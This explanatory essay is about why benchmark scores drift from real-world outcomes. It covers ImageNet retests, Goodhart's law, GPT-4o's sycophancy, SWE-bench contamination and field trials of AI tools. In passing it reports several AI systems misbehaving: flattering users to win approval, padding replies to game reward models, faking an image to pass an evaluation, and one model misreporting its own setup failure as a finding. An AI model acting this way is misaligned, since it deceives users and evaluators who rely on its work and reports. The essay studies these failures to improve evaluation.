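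Donoho's argument is an interpretation of history, and computers and datasets also grew enormously over the same decades. The arrangement also has drawbacks. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) objects that a higher score shows that a method works but not why, and that competing for the best score favours laboratories with the most computing power.

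### Whether rankings survive new tests

Researchers who tune their models on the same test set for years may end up fitting its particular cases. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists this among the standard objections to benchmarks, along with gaming and poor transfer to the real world.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether classifiers stay accurate on new images by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. They drew the pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the model with the best original score from 82.9% to 72.2%.

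The order of the models hardly changed, however. The best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2, whereas the newest models should have lost most of their lead if a decade of tuning had mainly taught researchers the quirks of the old images. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. The ranking was less stable among models with nearly equal scores. The model that had been fourth on ImageNet came first, and the former leader came third with almost the same score.

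Later tests used data less like the original. For ImageNot, Hardt and a colleague collected noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained six important models of the ImageNet era from scratch on these images, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore treats rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka largely agree, but they cite a study in which the gaps between models shrank when experts gave each image every label that fitted it.

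This is strong evidence for a researcher choosing between training methods for images. It is less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether a model will be right 83% or 72% of the time. These tests mostly kept accuracy as the metric and changed the cases. They show that researchers had not simply fitted the old images, but a ranking can stay the same across new test sets if they all reward the same wrong thing.

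### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

People usually call this danger Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical patterns that break down when governments rely on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which could affect a chatbot scored on its replies.

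| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses for luck | The winning version happened to get lenient markers |
| Extremal | A pattern among ordinary cases fails at the extremes | A few warnings make advice safer, but fifty bury it |
| Causal | An action raises the score without affecting the goal | Informative replies tend to be longer, so the chatbot pads its replies |
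| Adversarial | Somebody with another aim exploits the metric | A company trains its chatbot on the test questions |

The padding example comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022). The forms often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome and the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation leaves the familiar range.

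To calculate the regressional form in a simple case, suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Quality and noise vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's true quality is about 1.8.

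| Candidates tried | Best score | True quality of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

As the search goes on, the winning score overstates true quality by more, but the winner's true quality still rises. A team that knows how noisy its test is can correct the overstatement by halving the winning score. It can also reduce the noise by using more test cases. Four times as many cases per candidate would halve the standard deviation of the noise, and the top scorer among 100 candidates would then have a true quality of about 2.2. Using the same total number of cases to run the original test on 400 candidates would give about 2.1.

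### When more searching makes things worse

The result depends on the noise following a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. Suppose instead that the score measures quality exactly, except that one candidate in 100 happens to exploit a bug worth 20 points. A search through 10 candidates has a 10% chance of including one, and the winner's average quality is 1.4. A search through 100 has a 63% chance of including one, which then wins whatever its quality, so the winner's average quality falls to 1.1.

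Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that demanding ever higher scores eventually brings expected quality back to that of a candidate picked at random, if the metric's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. A heavy tail means that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, so an enormous score most likely reflects one enormous error rather than unusual quality. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, and they distinguish cases in which over-optimising is merely useless from those in which it does harm.

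Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's replies during training in place of people. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts roughly followed a bell curve, and the other model gave a similar result on random text. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores are only indirect evidence of how the errors behave, and Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the errors are not independent of quality. Capping the score prevents the worst case, because no single error can then be enormous.

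### The chatbot that learned to flatter

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, a mixture of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened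 the main signal that had limited flattery.

The problem got past several tests. The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's own test sets. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said that HH seemed off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released HH based on the metrics it had.

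A thumbs-up may mean that a reply helped or that it was pleasant to read, so a model can get more of them through flattery alone. The A/B test used new conversations with real users, but it couldn't expose this problem because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new training signal.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. There is also evidence that flattery arises earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After learning from example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the flattery score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine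 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. None of these models learned from live thumbs-up data, so the finding does not contradict OpenAI's account of one update, but it does suggest that removing the thumbs-up signal would not rid a chatbot of flattery.

The rollback is another example. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. That version had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

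Daily return has a similar weakness as a metric. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, but frequent use is poor evidence that a user is doing well. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

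### What people click on and what they want

Social media companies have optimised for this kind of behaviour for much longer. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. In the company's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of the latest posts.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people also preferred the tweets that engagement ranking showed them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that engagement ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which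 list each came from. The table gives the difference that engagement ranking made, in standard deviations of the ratings for the latest tweets.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
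| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected, so engagement had some value as a metric. But the ranking did worse on political tweets, where it selected much angrier material that people said they did not want. A platform that tracked only time spent would have missed this problem and considered the ranking a success.

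Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan, mostly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want, rather than by what they click on, is therefore not neutral. A platform still has to decide whether a feed that people endorse should also expose them to views they dislike.

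The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time. Other researchers changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side. There is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences select different tweets, but much weaker evidence that the difference changes people's politics.

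### Why OpenAI dropped a coding benchmark

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its new code passes a set of tests that it can't see. Many of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models.

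OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

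They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that was not in the description, which caused many working solutions to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages cover only the problems that o3 found hard. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best result.

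Some models had seen the problems or their repairs in training, which is known as contamination. This happens because the projects and their repairs are public and end up in the models' training text. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Google's model did so given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning referred to a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the description did not mention it.

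The two faults made each other worse. When a test requires something that the description omits, a model is helped by remembering the solution, not by skill. As scores approached the highest level achievable without memorization, further gains were increasingly likely to come from it, so the benchmark was least informative about the best models. OpenAI's probing proves that contamination happened but does not measure how many points it added.

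Differences in training data may explain why ImageNet's rankings held up for a decade while SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months. Most of the image models learned from a fixed training set, and the danger was that their designers would indirectly adapt them to the test. Language models learn from much of the public web, which can include the test's answers.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which contamination was rarer. The best score there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70% of the problems were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Even a sound test checks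 only what the code does, not whether a project's maintainers would accept it.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers have several ways to keep a score and a goal together, and each works against some of these failures and not others.

| Remedy | Main cost | Best evidence for it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh or hidden tests | Writing and checking new cases | New image tests separated real progress from fitting the test | A metric that rewards the wrong thing |
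| Limits on secondary metrics | Measuring more, and losing some good versions by chance | Re-ranked tweets with less hostility | Harms that nobody thought to measure |
| Stopping early | Giving up real gains | Experiments with reward models | Faults that were there from the start |
| Reading outputs by hand | Experts' time | Testers' doubts about GPT-4o; engineers' audits of coding tests | Rare problems |

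The evidence is strongest for using fresh tests, at least to guard against luck and memorised answers. Small differences in how a team collects the cases can move scores by ten points, so the team also has to run the old version of its system on the new test. Keeping a test secret takes more work. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI had experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which it describes as resource-intensive. An easier precaution is to put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary, in the test files so that developers can filter them out of training data, but this depends on every developer doing so.

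A limit on a secondary metric works like the minimum standard for the grocery app's allergy photos. For example, OpenAI decided to add a test for flattery to its release process after the GPT-4o update. Each added limit makes it more likely that a harmless version will be rejected. If such a version has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Using the second metric only to break ties avoids this problem. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people wanted and broke ties in favour of less hostile ones, hostility towards opponents fell greatly, without the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-break didn't lower the score on the main metric, though they tried it only on each person's 20 or so tweets.

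Stopping early is easy to carry out but hard to time. Gao and colleagues used one model as a stand-in for human judgement and optimised replies against other models that imitated it. Past a certain point, the scores from the imitating models kept rising while the stand-in's scores fell. Developers often limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point during training. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can greatly raise its average score by very occasionally producing an extreme reply, which hardly changes its overall behaviour. When the noise follows a bell curve, stopping too early gives up real improvement. In the earlier example, stopping at 10 candidates instead of 100 reduces the improvement from 1.8 to 1.1. A team therefore needs a separate measure of the goal to know when to stop.

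Reading outputs is the only one of the four that can reveal a problem nobody has identified. Someone who reads 100 random replies has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 3% of replies, but only a 10% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. Including the replies whose scores rose most since the last version helps, because any trick the metric rewards should be common among them. Software can also narrow the search. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 problems, and the engineers reviewed only those.

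The GPT-4o case makes the evidence for human judgement look stronger than it is, because cases where a team's unease proved groundless go unreported. But the testers' doubts could have prompted a quick check for flattery before the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch on such grounds even when the A/B results look good. For such a commitment to matter, a team has to decide, before it sees the scores, who can stop a release.

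## Testing whether the score predicts results in use

OpenAI's testers had doubts about a version of GPT-4o that scored well, and its behaviour after release proved them right. A team can get firmer evidence than a tester's doubts by measuring what a system achieves in use and comparing the results with its score. The check has five steps:

1. Name the outcome that matters. For the bank, this might be the money customers lose to fraud and the number who leave after the bank blocks an honest payment.
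2. Measure that outcome on a sample of real use.
3. Compare the outcome with the score.
4. Find out how well people do by the same standard.
5. Repeat the check when the system, its users or their work changes.

The sample should include outputs that the metric marks as failures. A team that reviews only outputs marked as successes will learn how often the metric is too lenient, but not how often it is too strict. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the success rate precisely. If 60 of 100 outputs succeed, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

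As with ImageNet, a score can rank systems correctly without showing how well they will perform elsewhere. If two chatbots score 90% and 80% on a benchmark but resolve 50% and 40% of customers' problems, the benchmark is a good guide to which one to buy, but not to whether either should replace staff who resolve 60%.

People need to be measured by the same standard as the system because experts disagree. If experts reject a fifth of their colleagues' sound work, a system whose work was always sound would score only 80%.

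The sample has to come from the whole system, because one model can behave differently in different products. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical tools built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

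An experiment in the same paper suggests that the check should be repeated when the model changes. Its 180 transcripts came from three models, each used with four sets of instructions. An instruction to help users verify the answer raised one model's score for this quality to the top of the scale but made no measurable difference to another's. A hospital that switches to a new model therefore can't assume that its old instructions still work. It is unlikely to learn this from benchmarks, since none of the 11 that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited scored whether a reply helps the user check it. The coders gave credit only for qualities that a benchmark explicitly scores, so the audit doesn't show how the models behave.

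### Four ways to measure results

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Practitioners judge outputs as they would judge a colleague's work | Whether the work meets a professional standard | What users do with the output |
| Silent running | The system processes live cases, but staff don't see its output | Errors and the number of alerts on current cases | Whether staff would act on the output |
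| A/B test | A random share of users gets the new version | Changes in behaviour that the company records | Slow effects, and anything the company does not record |
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign people or tasks at random and measure a chosen outcome | What difference the system makes | Effects in other settings or with later versions |

Expert review is the quickest to arrange and can rule out a bad system before anyone relies on it. Silent running puts no patient or customer at risk from the system's mistakes, and it shows whether live data resemble the test set. Neither can establish that anyone benefits, because the benefit depends on how people respond to the system's output.

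An A/B test is also a randomised experiment, but it usually differs from a trial in the outcome it measures. Companies tend to track clicks, time spent and return visits because their software already records them. A company could instead follow up a random sample of users and ask whether their problem was solved, making the A/B test a small trial of the outcome the company cares about.

Trials need many people when the expected benefit is modest. If 30% of people make the right decision without a system, a trial needs about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Detecting a rise to 35% takes nearly 1,400 in each group. A team that can't recruit that many people may have to settle for expert review and silent running, and make weaker claims about the system's benefit.

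### A sepsis model checked against hospital records

The best-known check of a deployed medical model needed only stored scores and patient records, much as silent running does. The model, which Epic offered to the many American hospitals that use its record-keeping software, estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics can save the patient. Epic's documentation listed an AUC-ROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

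*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The AUC-ROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Number of hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays that the model flagged | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
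| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Sepsis cases that the model missed | 1,709 (67% of cases) |
| Sepsis cases that it flagged | 843 |
| Flagged cases without timely antibiotics | 183 |

About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. But an alert helps little if the doctor has already started antibiotics, so the last row matters most. The model flagged 38 stays for every patient whose treatment it might have sped up. Precision and recall cannot measure this, because they count cases doctors had already spotted the same as cases doctors had missed.

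The study covers one hospital system and an old version of the model. It also cannot show what staff would have done with the 183 useful alerts. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) suggests comparing the times of alerts and doctors' actions to see whether staff followed the alerts, ignored them or relied on them too much. It also suggests breaking the results down by ward and tracking them over time.

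### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, are the obvious experts to judge AI-written code. A repair can pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI dropped, and still be badly written or break something else. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported what maintainers thought of repairs that had passed the tests.

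Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the models' scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

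To allow for disagreement among experts, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which adjusts a rate of 34% to 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 33% with the adjustment, or 23% without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. These averages imply that they would reject about four in ten with the adjustment and six in ten without it.

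The 68% is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 points, or as high as 81%, which would make it about 30. There would still be a gap at either rate, but its size is less certain than the reported standard error suggests, because METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty.

Maintainers could also rate, as a percentage, how close each change was to being acceptable. Counting every change rated above 80% as acceptable gave similar results, although about 85% of the human-written changes reached 80%. Maintainers rejecting almost-finished work therefore can't explain the gap.

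The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes explain how the score missed real differences between models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 problems, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the extra passing solutions were poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only three more than Opus and improved mainly in code quality. A developer relying on the automated score would have concluded that most of the progress came with Opus rather than with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

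METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many complaints about style. METR made the review easier for the models by removing stray debugging files and asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. The review was also less realistic than a normal one because maintainers worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes.

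The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be a different size for current models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### Developers with and without AI

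Even a change that a maintainer accepts may have taken longer to produce with AI than without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

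The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. A user survey would therefore have given the wrong answer, even about something as easy to notice as time. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising given the maintainers' verdicts.

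The result soon went out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported a follow-up with newer tools. With AI, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time, and new recruits an estimated 4% less. Both margins of error include a slowdown, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

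METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and others did not submit tasks that they did not want to do without it. The trial probably missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time, so it may well have underestimated the benefit. A fair comparison is hard to arrange once people rely on a tool, which is a reason to run the trial early and keep the results as a baseline.

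### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The gap between a model's score and its users' results can be much wider when the users aren't experts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten, named conditions that might explain them, and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

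Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The design separates the models' knowledge from their usefulness by comparing the models alone, people with a model and people without one. People conversing with a model named conditions correctly about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone, so a test of the models alone would have greatly overstated how much they could help with this task.

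The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Existing benchmarks did not predict these problems. Simulated conversations, in which a program plays the patient, did not predict them either, perhaps because a simulated patient is more likely than a real one to mention the detail that matters.

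The participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The three models are also well behind current ones. A newer model may ask more follow-up questions, which could narrow the gap, but a higher score on a medical exam would not be evidence of that. The team would have to repeat the comparison with people to find out.

### Tests on real work in late 2026

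Current models do far better on benchmarks than the ones in these trials, so the research group Epoch AI has tested them on its own staff's work. The idea began with one employee, who chose three tasks that people had done there, and the models failed all of them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he argues that judging such work by hand is an underrated way to track AI's effect on jobs.

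The expanded version had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models were each given about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about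 the models.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

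These tests cover a few tasks at one organisation, so the models might rank differently at a law firm or a design studio. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping a task that models have mastered lowers their average, so the averages understate progress. An organisation that copies the method should keep such tasks in a separate list. It should also grade some of its employees' finished work by the same requirements, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes they saw.

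The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, from architecture and animation to audio and data analysis. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, which the organisers collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

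When the index appeared in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within about eight months. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

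The earlier increase came partly from better models and partly from a better setup. The organisers gave the newer models professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. They argue that this is closer to how companies use the models. The projects are real commissions, but the evaluators are not the clients who paid for them, and nobody tested how well the models would handle a client who changed their mind halfway through. Even so, a rise from six projects to about 99 in 13 months is large enough that any field result about AI agents should be reported with its date.

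### Where scores did predict results

Field tests have also found some scores useful, though usually for narrower purposes than their users intended. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge's overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

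| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, so it would have been good enough to choose between them, at least in a comparison this small. But it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three, though it had been accurate on the older ones. One newer model had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and catching this meant opening the 3D file, which the judge could not do reliably. Teams that check an automated judge once and then use it on every later model risk the same error.

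A low score can also be more informative than a high one. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed SWE-bench's tests, covering 27 problems, as well as changes that had passed. They would have accepted a failed change for only one of the problems. Failing the tests therefore predicted the maintainers' judgment much better than passing them did. A project could reasonably discard changes that fail the tests and have a maintainer review the rest.

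That conclusion depends on a sample so small that the true share of wrongly failed problems could be as high as 19%. OpenAI found many more unfair tests when it audited problems that a strong model kept failing. The two results are compatible, because unfair tests are bound to be more common among the problems that good models fail. Together they suggest that the filter becomes less reliable as models improve.

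Epoch's chart-making task is the most direct example of a score that predicted results in use. Epoch judged Fable 5.1's charts by the standard it applies to employees, found most of them acceptable, and now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The criteria were close to the real decision, since a chart was acceptable if Epoch would have used it. The benchmark index was further from any decision Epoch had to make. The models that led on Epoch's tasks in October ranked near the top of the index, but the index did not separate two November models whose results on the tasks differed by 17 points.

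These successes are fewer than the failures, but that is weak evidence of how often scores mislead, because a researcher who finds that a metric works as expected has less to write about, and a company that finds the same may not publish anything.

### Measuring change in what users can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a different outcome for these tests. They argue that evaluators of generative AI should measure how the system changes people's ability to reach their goals, and not just the quality of what it produces. They call this change utility and write it as

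U = C_after − C_before

where C is a list of measures of what a person can do, such as how good their decisions are and how much they remember. The result depends on the person, the goal, the setting and the time of measurement.

The starting point can be either the person's ability before they began using the system or their ability without it at the time of the test. These can differ. For example, a student might solve 50% of a set of problems at the start of term, then 80% with an AI tutor and 45% without it at the end. The tutor gives her 35 points of help while she uses it, but her own ability has fallen by 5 points. Someone who tested only her assisted performance would judge the tutor a clear success.

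However, the formula subtracts "before" from "after", which gives a system's effect only if nothing else would have changed. Students usually improve during a term, and if similar students without the tutor went from 50% to 60%, the tutor's effect on the student's own ability would be −15 points, not −5. Mondal and Bhardwaj do call for comparing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, and that comparison makes the formula usable.

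They also want results for each kind of user. In their invented example, a company with 5,000 engineers considers a coding assistant that solves 89% of benchmark problems and speeds up work by 32%. A fuller evaluation gives the assistant a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors, whose skills decline, and −0.5 for security review. To reach a decision, the company would still need to weight these scores, which brings back the problem of how to combine them.

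To show that the problem is widespread, Mondal and Bhardwaj list 28 cases from education, software, health care and law. The cases include the sepsis model, the health programme that predicted cost, and lawyers who cited court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't say how they chose the cases, their count varies between 24, 25 and 28, and all the cases are failures. The cases show that good scores can coexist with bad results in many fields, but they can't support the claim that the gap is "systematic", which would require a sample that could have included successes.

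The cases also differ in strength. The case about AI-written summaries infers from older research on memory that summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. The sepsis case describes the model's AUC in outside testing as "high or reasonable", although the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

Companies might object that they already monitor their systems after release, much as regulators track the side effects of drugs. Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that monitoring is essential, but reply that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. It may also fail to reveal the cause. If patients do badly after a hospital introduces an alert, the fault could lie with the model, with doctors' responses to it or with how the ward is organised.

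The reply is strongest where harm is serious and hard to reverse. It is weaker when a company can introduce a system gradually, because releasing it first to a random tenth of users limits the damage and provides a comparison group. The choice of outcome seems at least as important as the timing, since more monitoring of users' approval would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

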